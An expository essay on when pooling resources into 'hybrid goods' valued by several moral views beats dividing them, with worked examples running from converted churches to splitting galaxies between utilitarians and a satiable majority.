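# Joint production of goods valued by several value systems at once

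## When one shared use of resources beats dividing them

People who disagree about what is worth having may still have to decide together how to use money, land or other shared resources. The obvious peaceful arrangement is to divide the resources and let each side use its part as it likes. In joint production, the parties instead pool their resources to make something they all value, though usually for different reasons. Economists have studied the productive side of this since the nineteenth century. Philosophers and researchers who think about the long-term future took it up more recently, because they expect large resources and lasting disagreement to coexist. Both groups need to know when pooling gives each party more than dividing would, and how much more.

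Suppose a county has several dozen decaying churches, and two trustees control a legacy of £10 million. One trustee cares that old buildings survive, and the other cares that people play and hear music. It costs £500,000 to restore a church faithfully, build a small concert hall, or convert a church into a concert room. If the trustees divide the money evenly, the county gets ten restored churches and ten halls. They could instead pool it and convert twenty churches. The preservationist dislikes the added stage and lighting, and values a converted church at 80 percent of a faithfully restored one. The musician values it at 80 percent of a purpose-built hall because the acoustics are worse. The twenty conversions are therefore worth sixteen restored churches to the preservationist and sixteen halls to the musician, while dividing the money would give each of them ten.

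Each trustee holds a *value system*, or *view*, which ranks outcomes by what they are worth in themselves. The trustees *split* the money if they divide it between their views and spend each share in the way that is best according to its view. The converted church is a *hybrid good*, a single use of resources designed to have high value according to two or more views. The *yield* of a use on a view is its value according to that view, as a fraction of the most value the same resources could produce according to that view. The yield is *a* on the first view and *b* on the second, and here both are 0.8.

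Both trustees so far hold *linear* views, on which doubling the resources always doubles the value, if they are used equally well. On a *satiable* view, a limited amount of resources is enough to achieve nearly all the possible value. A musician who wanted ten halls and no more would have a satiable view, and the split would already have given her everything she wanted.

If we plot every possible use of the legacy on a graph, with its value on the first view along one axis and its value on the second along the other, the *frontier* is the outer edge of the points. It contains the outcomes where value on one view can't increase without value on another decreasing. Hoberg and Baumgärtner (2014), in *Value pluralism, trade-offs and efficiencies*, define the same property for values such as equality or freedom and call it value-efficiency. They also point out that with two values, every gain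 for one on the frontier is a loss for the other, but with three or more, two can still rise together while a third falls. So a plan that pleases two parties more and more isn't necessarily an improvement that everyone had overlooked, because it may leave someone else worse off.

### Swapping acts and sharing a product

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015), the best-known account of cooperation between people with different moral views, begins with a deal between two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals as much as she can. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He thinks that animals do not matter morally, and eats meat mostly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that he will give up meat and she will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Neither would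 have made the change for its own sake, but both think the deal makes the world better, and either can end it at any time.

Ord calls this *moral trade*, an exchange after which each party believes, by its own moral view, that the world is better or its duties are better met. The exchange must be possible because the parties' moral views differ. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, that is an ordinary trade even if their moral views differ, because the swap doesn't depend on that difference.

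Victoria and Paul trade a diet for a donation, and each friend acts mainly for the sake of what the other will do. (Victoria cares somewhat about poverty and used to give about $100 a year.) A hybrid good, by contrast, is a single thing that both parties value. An agreement to produce it can still count as moral trade, but neither party has to give up one thing to get another.

Ord sees two problems of trust in a deal like Victoria and Paul's. Each has to believe that the other is keeping to it, year after year, and would not have done the same thing anyway. Paul, for example, might have been about to give up meat. With a converted church, the first problem mostly disappears once the building is finished, apart from the upkeep, but a trustee can still exaggerate what she would have done with her half of the money.

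### From wool and mutton to hybrid goods

Economists first encountered joint production in farming. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall used the term joint products for things that have a common origin and cannot easily be produced separately, such as beef and hides, or wheat and straw. In the wool districts of Australia, farmers exported the wool but had to sell the mutton at home, where demand was low, so the price of the wool had to cover almost the whole cost of both. After an industry developed to preserve meat for export, the price of mutton rose and the meat began to cover its share of the cost.

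The proportions are not fixed, either. After foreign wool began to reach England, breeders crossed and selected their sheep to produce heavy meat at an early age, and accepted somewhat worse wool. Marshall thought that very few pairs of joint products cost exactly as much together as one of them costs alone. For hybrid goods, this suggests that a designer can usually raise one yield by letting the other fall, and that it would be surprising if both equaled 1.

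Marshall also records that the economist Dewsnup proposed in 1914 that products be called joint when their total cost is lower in one plant than in separate plants. Economists now call the savings a firm makes by producing several things together *economies of scope*.

In the examples so far, two buyers take different things, a fleece and a carcass, whereas with a hybrid good they value the same thing and neither takes it away. Weymark recounts in *Shared Consumption* (2003) that James Buchanan took a step toward this case in 1966, when he argued that Marshall's theory of joint supply extends to impure public goods, which several people enjoy at once but with some crowding or exclusion. Weymark builds a model of such sharing in which ordinary private goods and pure public goods are special cases.

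In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether groups that never agree about ethics could still reach a future that each thinks is close to the best. They call two views *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even where the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. Their example is a society that is both very blissful and very wise. They claim that putting all the resources into a hybrid good, which both views value, can sometimes achieve much more on both views than dividing the resources evenly between the two sides.

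### The test for two linear views

We can state exactly when one shared use beats a split. Suppose there are two linear views and, for now, that each side's favourite use is worthless to the other, so the musician gets nothing from a silent, perfectly restored church. If resources total 1 and the first side holds a share *s*, a split gives it *s* and the second side 1 − *s*.

Now put some amount *h* of the resources into a hybrid good with yields *a* and *b*. It produces *ha* on the first view and *hb* on the second. To produce those same two amounts separately, through pure uses, the parties would need *ha* + *hb*. The hybrid therefore saves resources exactly when *h*(*a* + *b*) is more than *h*, that is, when

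*a* + *b* > 1.

The parties can divide the saving, *h*(*a* + *b* − 1), between their pure uses, and both get more value than the split gives them. If *a* + *b* is 1 or less, there is no saving, and any mixture of hybrid and pure uses gives the two sides values that add up to at most 1. The split already gives them *s* and 1 − *s*, which add up to 1, so one side can gain only if the other loses. This is Dewsnup's comparison of joint with separate cost, applied to value.

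The sum *a* + *b* is the amount of resources the two sides would need, working separately, to match one unit of the hybrid. The test therefore does not require totaling gains across moral theories, which Ord doubts can be done sensibly.

For the converted churches, the yields add up to 1.6. If both sides start with equal shares and put everything into the hybrid, each goes from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose instead that the only available conversion keeps an echo that ruins most music, and that the yields are 0.7 for the preservationist and 0.2 for the musician. If the trustees spend everything on conversions, the preservationist rises to 0.7 and the musician drops to 0.2. For the preservationist to keep her 0.5, five sevenths of the money must go to conversions. If the other two sevenths go to new halls, the musician gets 0.2 × 5/7 + 2/7, or about 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 she had under the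 split. Because the yields add up to only 0.9, no mixture that includes conversions can leave both sides with at least 0.5.

A hybrid can benefit both sides even if one of them would refuse to spend all the money on it. With yields of 0.9 and 0.3, converting every church would again leave the musician below her half, so she would refuse. But the yields sum to 1.2, and because this is more than 1, a mix of conversions and halls can give both sides more than half. If the trustees put five eighths of the money into conversions and three eighths into halls, each side gets about 0.56. The halls serve as a side payment to the musician. Ord describes something similar, in which two people work together on one person's project and that person redirects some of her charitable giving to a cause the other chooses.

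Any two parties that each hold a share of the resources can gain from a hybrid whose yields add up to more than 1, however large or small their shares. The size of the shares does affect how much of the hybrid the parties will want to make and what each would accept.

In most real disagreements, each side's favourite use has some value to the other. If that value is *c*, a unit of resources in a pure use contributes 1 + *c* to the two yields together, rather than the 1 assumed earlier, so the hybrid is better than a split only if *a* + *b* > 1 + *c*. If the musician gets 0.4 from a restored church, and the preservationist 0.4 from a new hall, the split is already worth 0.7 to each of them, and twenty converted churches at 0.8 are only a modest improvement. The more each side values the other's favourite use, the less they gain from a hybrid.

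When the sides work against each other, *c* is negative and the threshold falls. In Ord's second example, Rebecca and Christopher are each about to give $1,000, she to a charity that opposes a gun control bill and he to one that supports it. An onlooker points out that the gifts cancel out, so they send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which both think is a good charity. Here *c* is −1 and the threshold is 0, so any use that both of them value at all beats the split. Oxfam wasn't designed as a compromise between two views on guns, but the same arithmetic applies. Ord also considers a case where each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Then *c* is −½ and the threshold is ½, so if both rate Oxfam equally, a dollar to Oxfam must be worth more than a quarter as much to each as a dollar to their own campaign. Ord reaches the same figure directly by comparing $2,000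 for Oxfam with what amounts to $500 for the campaign.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear views will often pass the test. If each side wants the most value per unit of resources, and each has a highly specific view of what provides it, a compromise is unlikely to achieve much more for either than separate use would. Similarity between the views may not help. In their example, Annie and Bob both prize worship but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob agree that no single act can worship both deities, so each probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with the other.

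This seems right as a warning, though the test does show how good a hybrid has to be. If each pure use is worthless to the other side, a hybrid that treats two views alike must keep more than half of the value on each to beat dividing the resources, which is well short of near-perfection. Whether real designs reach that threshold depends on the particular goods and can't be settled by algebra.

### How large the gain can be

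A party with a share *s* of the resources gets *s* from the split. The most it could get is 1, which is what it would get if all the resources went to its favourite use. So a hybrid can multiply what that party gets by at most 1/*s*. If there are *n* equal parties, each can at best multiply its position by *n*, so two equal parties can at best double theirs. With unequal shares, a party with a tenth of the resources might get up to ten times what the split gives it, while its partner with nine tenths can get at most a ninth more.

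In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor treat this ceiling as a reason to look elsewhere for very large gains. Two partners who each achieve 99.999 percent of the possible value have only doubled what they had. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid good that is nearly optimal for 100 value systems at once, and Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor do not expect one to exist in most cases. They put more hope in *consensus goods*, which many parties value for their own sake, though each party may value its private aims far more.

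Smaller gains require lower yields, however. If a hybrid gives each of *n* equal parties the same fraction *y* of its optimum, each party gets *n* times *y* as much as it would from an equal split. With 100 parties, a design that gave each one 5 percent of its optimum would give each five times what it would get from the split. It is hard to say whether such a design is a poor hybrid good or a consensus good.

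The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the sides neither help nor harm each other. Two equal parties that each get 0.4 from the other's favourite use start at 0.7 and can gain at most 43 percent. If each party's favourite use instead takes 0.5 from the other, they start at 0.25 and can reach at most four times that. Rebecca and Christopher start at zero because their gifts cancel out, so their gain can't be expressed as a multiple. At the other extreme, a satiable view that already gets 0.95 from its half can gain little more.

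### The choice of baseline

All these figures measure a gain over a peaceful split, but writers on compromise often use a different baseline. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing for control of the whole future, each with an even chance of taking everything. Victory is worth 100 to a side and defeat 0, so each expects 50 from the race and would do better with a compromise worth about 60.

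A compromise worth 60 to each side may or may not be better than dividing the territory. If the value to each side rose linearly with the amount of territory, half would be worth 50 to each, and the compromise would be better. But Tomasik thinks both sides have diminishing returns, because each can satisfy its most important concerns first. Half of the territory might then be worth 70 to each, and dividing it would be better than the compromise.

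For linear views, an even chance of everything has the same expected value as half of everything, so the two baselines coincide if fighting causes no losses. (Similarly, lotteries between two options form a straight line on Ord's graph if both parties are risk-neutral.) Real fights do cause losses, but the parties can avoid these losses by dividing the resources, without designing anything. In Tomasik's example, two evenly matched bull seals that would fight over a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid injury. Tomasik also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a negotiated settlement, on terms close to each side's chance of winning, to a war.

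Some resources cannot be split, since a river, for example, either has a dam or does not. Ord's baseline is the default, meaning whatever would happen if the parties made no deal. He points out that a party will refuse any option that is worse for it than the default, even one on the frontier. If the parties cannot divide the thing in dispute and would fight over it without a deal, shared use should be compared with that fight.

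When two sides can divide the resources, comparing a hybrid good only with a fight overstates the hybrid's benefit. Suppose two equal sides value resources linearly and a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources, so that each side expects 0.4. A hybrid that yields 0.8 to each side doubles that, but the first 0.1 of the gain comes from avoiding the fight, and an equal division would also have secured it. A hybrid that yields 0.45 to each side would also look like progress to negotiators who considered only the fight, but each side would get 0.05 less than from an equal division.

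## Two moral views that divide the galaxies between them

Sometimes a division already gives both sides nearly everything they want, so a hybrid good can add almost nothing. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and think a free and happy society of modest size achieves most of the value there could be. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who would use every resource to produce the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into its utopia, the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, and each group gets a future very close to the best it could have.

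The utilitarians lose very little by giving up the Milky Way. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that our civilisation could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is linear in the number of galaxies, the Milky Way is worth one 20-billionth of the total.

The majority gives up little because its view is satiable. Suppose *x* galaxies give it a value of *x*/(*x* + 0.001), which has an upper limit of 1. A thousandth of a galaxy then provides half of that value, the Milky Way provides 0.999, and the other 19,999,999,999 galaxies together would add only 0.001. The majority may be even easier to satisfy than this. By Tomasik's count, a thousandth of the Milky Way contains at least 100 million stars, while the utopia Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind fits inside our solar system.

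Suppose a hybrid galaxy serves the majority 0.8 times as well as a galaxy of its own, and the utilitarians 0.8 times as well as one of theirs. The yields add up to 1.6, so the hybrid easily passes the test *a* + *b* > 1. The parties need 1.25 hybrid galaxies to match what the Milky Way gave the majority. Those 1.25 galaxies also give the utilitarians the equivalent of one of their own, which leaves them a quarter of a galaxy short of having everything, compared with one galaxy short under the division. The hybrid therefore gains them three quarters of a galaxy out of 20 billion, and even a perfect hybrid could gain them only one. If the parties converted every galaxy to the hybrid, the utilitarians would lose the equivalent of four billion galaxies and the majority would gain less than 0.001.

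The formula shows why the majority loses so little from the division, but not why the majority would agree to it. If the majority already owned half of every galaxy, swapping ten billion galaxies for one would leave it very slightly worse off. It needs another reason to agree, such as a risk of otherwise ending up with nothing or a preference for the particular galaxy it receives.

### Giving one side almost everything

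In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a case where the reason to compromise is the risk of ending up with nothing. They expect that advanced technology could produce *super-beneficiaries*, beings that get far more wellbeing from the same resources than people do. A digital mind might run thousands of times faster than a human brain, cost much less to sustain, or feel more intense pleasures. A utilitarian who could choose freely would give such minds everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

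Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. They suggest that from an ordinary human perspective, C may be at least 90 percent as good as A, because digital minds would make total resources so large. If nobody yet knows whether A or B will win, both sides can improve their prospects by settling on C. With even odds, for example, each side could expect only about half of what it wants without a settlement.

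The 90 percent is a judgement about human wants, and Shulman and Bostrom don't derive it. Under the formula used for the majority, humans would have to get half of all the value they care about from roughly one 90,000th of the resources. If the total is 20 billion galaxies, 0.01 percent is a generous allowance of two million galaxies. But the 90 percent would be badly wrong for a human who valued resources linearly, to whom C would be worth 0.01 percent of A.

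Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement is harder to keep than to describe. Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, so a basic income paid equally to everyone would soon fall below what a human needs to survive, and in a democracy the copies could vote to change the property rights that protect the human share. One remedy they propose is creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement. They ask whether that would be fair to those minds, and suggest checking each rule against how we would treat humans in the same position. For example, if people could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict reproduction. They are less sure about designing minds to consent, which many people would find troubling if someone did it to human children.

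A division of galaxies would be hard to enforce, because the parties could hardly watch each other. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. Delegates from its edge would take 55 million years to arrive, even as radio signals, and their decisions would take as long to get back. He therefore thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes. The factions could each receive a region, or agree on one compromise payload and send it everywhere, which would stop any faction from settling more than its fair share. So a shared design might be worth having for enforcement even where it adds almost no value otherwise.

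Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about contracts, which they think superintelligent AI could make unbreakable. Tomasik doubts that the settlers' goals would stay fixed for billions of years. If he is right, a contract made at the start would eventually bind settlers who no longer want what the people who signed it wanted.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should aim to give easily satisfied views their small share, since doing so gives up so little. How much this matters to someone unsure which view is right depends on a comparison that nobody knows how to make. In Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, they illustrate this by giving common-sense utopia a score of 0.8 on views that limit how good the future can be and 0.0001 on one that doesn't. To average these scores, we have to decide whether the gap between extinction and the best possible future is equally important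 on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that treating the gaps as equal is arbitrary.

### Dividing by kind, place, time and risk

A division can also benefit both sides when they want different resources, even if neither side is easily satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such differences to persist in a technologically mature society. Some groups might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their stars, and others might want to preserve unusually beautiful regions of space. Some might care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies.

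Suppose half of all resources are near and half are distant. One group values near resources three times as much as distant ones, and the other values distant resources three times as much as near ones. If they split each kind equally, each group gets 0.5 of the maximum value it could have. If the first group takes everything near and the second takes everything distant, each gets 0.75. Both views are still linear, but to beat this division, a hybrid that served the two groups equally well would have to give each more than 0.75. If both groups had valued near and distant resources alike, more than 0.5 would have been enough.

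Groups can also gain from trade when one is more impatient than the other. Suppose one group values a galaxy next century half as much as a galaxy now, and another values both equally. If the impatient group trades one and a half galaxies next century for one now, it gives up the equivalent of 0.75 galaxies now and receives 1. The patient group gains half a galaxy by waiting. Some groups might want resources soon for an unselfish reason, such as helping people already alive.

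Even an extremely advanced society may face some risks, because it might be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose a claim to three distant galaxies has an even chance of being worthless. A group with a linear view values the claim at 1.5, compared with 1 for a single safe galaxy. A group whose value grows with the square root of what it holds also values a safe galaxy at 1, but values the claim at only √3/2, or about 0.87. If the square-root group holds the claim and the linear group holds the safe galaxy, both gain by swapping.

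In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value in a way that makes this caution another form of diminishing returns. On their scale, a future has a value of 0.6 if it is as good as a 60 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. So if a guaranteed half of the resources is better than an even chance of all of them, that half must be worth more than half of the total value.

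### Why two linear views get only half each

Dividing the galaxies works much less well for two linear views that value the same resources in the same way. With equal shares, each gets half of what it wants, and neither trading galaxies nor holding a fair lottery for all of them can improve on that. They can do better only by using resources in ways that both value. The next case concerns whether such uses exist.

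Some views have increasing returns, so that two galaxies together are worth more than twice as much as one. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the reachable universe would then make a brain worth only a quarter as much as one made from all of it. Two such agents of equal strength would both prefer a fair lottery for everything to an equal division.

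| How value grows with resources | Value of half, for certain | Value of an even chance of all or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root (diminishing) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| In proportion (linear) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With the square (increasing) | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If a lottery is possible, two of Tomasik's agents would accept a hybrid only if each valued it at more than 0.5 of its own favourite. Suppose they could use all the matter to make one enormous brain that each valued at 0.4. Both would prefer it to dividing the matter, but both would still rather have the lottery. A lottery also leaves one side with nothing, so the loser has a strong reason to go back on the deal after the draw.

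Tomasik thinks agents of this kind are rare but warns against ruling them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill set increasing returns aside as very implausible, partly because someone with that view would accept a high risk of human extinction for a chance to settle space slightly faster. That is a reason to reject the view, but someone powerful might still hold it.

Shulman and Bostrom's discussion of the size of minds suggests how increasing returns could arise. If a mind's welfare grows faster than the resources needed to build it, a few giant minds will produce the most welfare, and if it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds will. They don't decide between these possibilities, but would find it suspicious if human-sized minds happened to be the most efficient. If there is a best size, even a very large one, a view based on total welfare becomes approximately linear in resources again,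 because twice the resources will build twice as many minds of that size.

### Which views will hold most of the resources

Whether division can settle most future disagreements depends on how common satiable views are among the people who control resources. Many philosophers are drawn to *bounded* views, which set a fixed limit on how good any possible world can be, because unbounded views seem to recommend absurd gambles. On a linear view, for instance, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guaranteed utopia that never leaves our solar system. The appeal of bounded views might suggest that many people will have views a modest share of resources can satisfy.

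Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that most bounded views would not behave that way. The most natural kind limits the value of the whole universe, which is probably far larger than the part we can see and may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range a curve with diminishing returns is almost straight. Under the formula used earlier, if aliens have already produced a thousand times as much good as we ever could, half of our resources will make at most 50.03 percent of the difference that all of them could make, wherever the limit lies.

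A view is satiable in practice only if it puts a low limit on the difference that humanity itself makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views hard to defend, because a person who holds one can prefer an option even though the alternative offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

They also think it more natural for a bounded view to count good and bad things separately, with diminishing returns to each. If one solar system's worth of good things achieves half of the possible value, then one solar system's worth of bad things can destroy as much. In their example, a civilisation fills all 10²² stars of the affectable universe and only one part in 10²² of that civilisation is bad, yet it still achieves less than half of the possible value.

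The majority has the Milky Way to itself, but by the same arithmetic it could lose half of what it gained from the division if the utilitarians devoted a single star system in their 20 billion other galaxies to something the majority finds terrible. Two groups like these would need to agree on what each may do with its share as well as on who gets what.

A view that subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the limit avoids this difficulty, but it has an odd consequence. If the good and bad across millions of galaxies cancelled out, adding one utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

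These arguments concern which moral views are plausible, but a division of the galaxies depends on what the parties care about. People can want a good life for their descendants near home, and care little about distant galaxies, without having a defensible theory of where value stops. So the weakness of bounded theories is only modest evidence that few people will be satiable.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor make a separate argument from wealth in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*. They expect that people will be extremely rich after AI surpasses human abilities, and that anyone with a linear aim will spend mostly on it. In their model, a person gets a value of √*x* from *x* dollars of basic goods and 0.025 from every dollar spent on a linear aim, simulations of themselves. The first $400 goes to basic goods, because each of those dollars adds more than 0.025 there, and the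 rest goes to simulations. Someone with $10,000 therefore spends 96 percent of it on simulations, and a billionaire spends nearly everything on them.

The timing of a bargain could therefore matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with such preferences might get most of what they want from basic goods if they bargained now. Once they are very rich, they will have plenty of basic goods and will want only more of whatever they value linearly.

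Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the argument from wealth, but doubt that it favours altruism. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies just to own them, or build ever more shrines to their own image. Someone might also want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. If the rival wants the same, no division or shared design can satisfy both.

The behavior of the rich today gives the argument little support. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. These figures are better evidence of how generous billionaires are than of whether their aims are linear, since a billionaire who keeps reinvesting may be pursuing a goal as limitless as charity.

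Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor say they are massively uncertain about what people will want in the long run. They point out that people today seem to spend a fixed fraction of their money on each kind of aim, and rarely change it when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they had thought. If that habit lasts, easily satisfied wants will continue to take a substantial share of spending even as people get richer.

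Even if satiable people begin with most of the resources, they may not keep them. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor expect them to sell most of what they have to people with linear views, who are more willing to exchange safe resources near Earth for a larger but riskier amount far away. Patience may have a similar effect, since people who don't discount the future save more and their wealth grows faster. Moorhouse and MacAskill caution that this process takes time, and there may not be enough of it if people make the most important decisions early and those decisions last.

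Linear views may also not stay linear in practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention in a note to *Better Futures* that classical utilitarians might decide to maximise the chance of producing infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would add less than the one before. *Better Futures* leaves this possibility for later work, and adds that these utilitarians would still want the future to go in a very specific way.

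Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic when the bargaining takes place, about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear preferences will be. Altruists would be overrepresented among them because few other people now care about anything on a cosmic scale. But they would still be a small minority among people who all want as many galaxies as they can get. These people would have to share the galaxies left after the satiable groups have taken the few they need.

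## A society designed to be both blissful and wise

Two equal sides that value the same galaxies linearly can each get more than half of what they want only through a hybrid good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of hedonists, who care only about bliss, and a second group that cares mainly about wisdom. The second group holds an *objective list theory*, on which some things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys them. The two groups could create a single society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

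Moorhouse and MacAskill give no numbers for this example, but invented ones can illustrate where a saving could come from. Suppose a blissful mind takes 10 units of energy to run. Six sustain its bliss, and four go to perception, memory and other functions that both kinds of mind use. A wise mind also takes 10, with six for its wisdom and four for the same functions. A mind that is both blissful and wise takes 16. The hedonists could have run 1.6 of their own minds on that energy, so their yield is 0.625. The other side's yield is the same, for a total of 1.25. Dividing the energy between the two sides would give a total of only 1, because separate minds would each need their own energy for the common functions.

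Now suppose engineers learn to produce the same bliss with one unit of energy, in a mind that has no perception or memory. A wise mind still takes 10 units, and one that is also blissful takes 11. The hedonists could have run 11 of their new minds on that energy, so their yield falls to 1/11, while the wisdom group's is 10/11. The yields now add up to exactly 1, so the shared society is no better than dividing the energy between the groups. This happens without either group changing its values, because the hedonists' new way of producing bliss takes less energy and doesn't use the perception and memory that both groups used to need.

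### How agreement could fade

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect technology to make people's aims diverge in much this way. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* compares hedonism and objective list theories with a third account of wellbeing, on which a life goes well if the person gets what she wants. Today all three imply similar ways of helping people, because money, education and health are useful for almost any purpose, and the things on objective lists, such as friendship, usually make people happier too. But if a civilisation could design new kinds of beings, the best ones to create might be very different under each account. It could fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth, and a believer in an objective list might think such a future had lost almost everything of value.

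The present agreement among theories of wellbeing may also partly reflect how philosophers choose them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in a note that accounts of wellbeing become popular by matching our intuitions about practical cases, and that those intuitions are fairly uniform. The accounts therefore agree about the cases we know. But they might differ widely when people apply them to unfamiliar minds, just as many different curves can pass through the same few points and then separate.

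In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two groups that each list their improvements to the world in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, but further down, perhaps very far from today's world, they have nothing more in common. A life designed for the most intense pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with few meaningful preferences left to satisfy, and further steps in that direction could make it worse in the eyes of someone who values satisfying preferences. MacAskill's summary of the essay says only that the agreement could disappear once people can optimise directly for what they ultimately value.

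Even two hedonists might not agree for long, because they would have to settle which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if there are no objective facts about value, shared human preferences are far too weak to lead both hedonists to the same answer out of an astronomical number of possibilities.

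This is why they doubt that hybrid goods will add much value for linear views whose best uses of resources are highly specific. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how specific those uses are or how much the two views have in common, and the size of the gain depends on both.

### Two deities and one temple

People with similar concerns may gain less from cooperating than people with different ones. Annie and Bob worship different deities, and each has less to gain from cooperating with the other than with Claudia, an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "narcissism of small differences" effect. If every hour of worship goes to one deity or the other, Annie's and Bob's yields add up to 1 however they arrange their hours. But Annie may not mind if her shrine stands in a forest, and Claudia may hardly mind its being there. If a forest with a shrine gives each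 of them a yield of 0.8, both do much better than they would with half the land each.

The example is less clear-cut if worship takes more than time. Suppose a temple takes half the resources needed for worship and the rites take the other half, and Annie and Bob can use one temple on alternate days. A temple with both sets of rites then takes 1.5 times the resources of a temple with one set, so sharing gives each of them two thirds of the best they could have, rather than half. They would lose this gain if one of them thought the other's rites defiled the building, or if both learned to worship just as well without a temple, as the hedonists learned to do without perception and memory.

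Moorhouse describes a real disagreement of this kind in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where he answers readers' questions about the series, though nobody there mentions hybrid goods by name. Some people think a great future must be recognisably human. Others, including supporters of what the writer Dan Faggella calls a "worthy successor", think it must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Moorhouse thinks there may be room for trade and compromise between them. A single society halfway between the two ideals might disappoint both groups, though, since each objects to what the other most wants. Dividing territory looks more promising, especially if the people who want a human future care mostly about the part of it near home.

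### Why the best designs differ

Two views can agree about most designs and still disagree about which is best. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis 2014) explains why this is so common. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but many thousands of American men who are taller than the average professional player don't play professionally. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander 2018) shows data in which grip strength and arm strength are strongly correlated, but a couple of people have a stronger grip than the person with the strongest arm.

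Lewis's explanation starts with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and the two are independent. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. They are probably close to average in conscientiousness, and with only ten of them, it would be surprising if any were two standard deviations above average. But about 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and some of those may well be two above average in conscientiousness. Since three plus two is more than four plus zero, the richest person is probably very intelligent but not the most intelligent. This happens even though intelligence never reduces conscientiousness in the model, even at the extreme.

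Among possible societies, the most blissful one probably isn't the wisest. But two groups that want to share a society only need a design that is good enough on both views. Whether the best compromise is good enough depends on how far it falls short of each group's favourite.

### Searching many designs for a compromise

We can estimate that shortfall with a new, illustrative model, which neither Lewis nor Moorhouse and MacAskill use. Its assumptions keep the arithmetic simple.

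A design is a recipe for using one unit of resources. Both views are linear. The two groups examine a very large number of designs and score each one for bliss and for wisdom. The scores on each view follow a normal distribution, and we count a typical design as worth nothing. Let *r* be the correlation between the bliss and wisdom scores. If *r* is 1, both views rank the designs identically. If it is 0, a design's bliss score doesn't help predict its wisdom score, and if it is negative, more blissful designs tend to be less wise.

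Suppose the best design on either view scores *M* standard deviations above a typical one. (*M* is about 3.2 in a search of a thousand designs and 4.9 in a search of a million.) To find a good compromise, the groups can add each design's two scores and choose the design with the highest total. Each score has a variance of 1, and the correlation adds 2*r*, so the total has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2*r*). The totals are also normally distributed, so the highest is about *M*√(2 + 2*r*).

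The gap between a design's two scores is independent of their total. In a large search, this gap is therefore small compared with the highest total, and each side gets about half of that total. Dividing by *M*, the most that either side could have had, gives

yield ≈ √(2 + 2*r*)/2 = √((1 + *r*)/2).

If the views are unrelated (*r* = 0), each side's yield is about 0.71. The total is about 1.41, so the shared design easily beats a division. The formula becomes exact only as the search grows without limit. With a million designs, the design that is best for the worse-off side gives that side about 0.65, still well above half.

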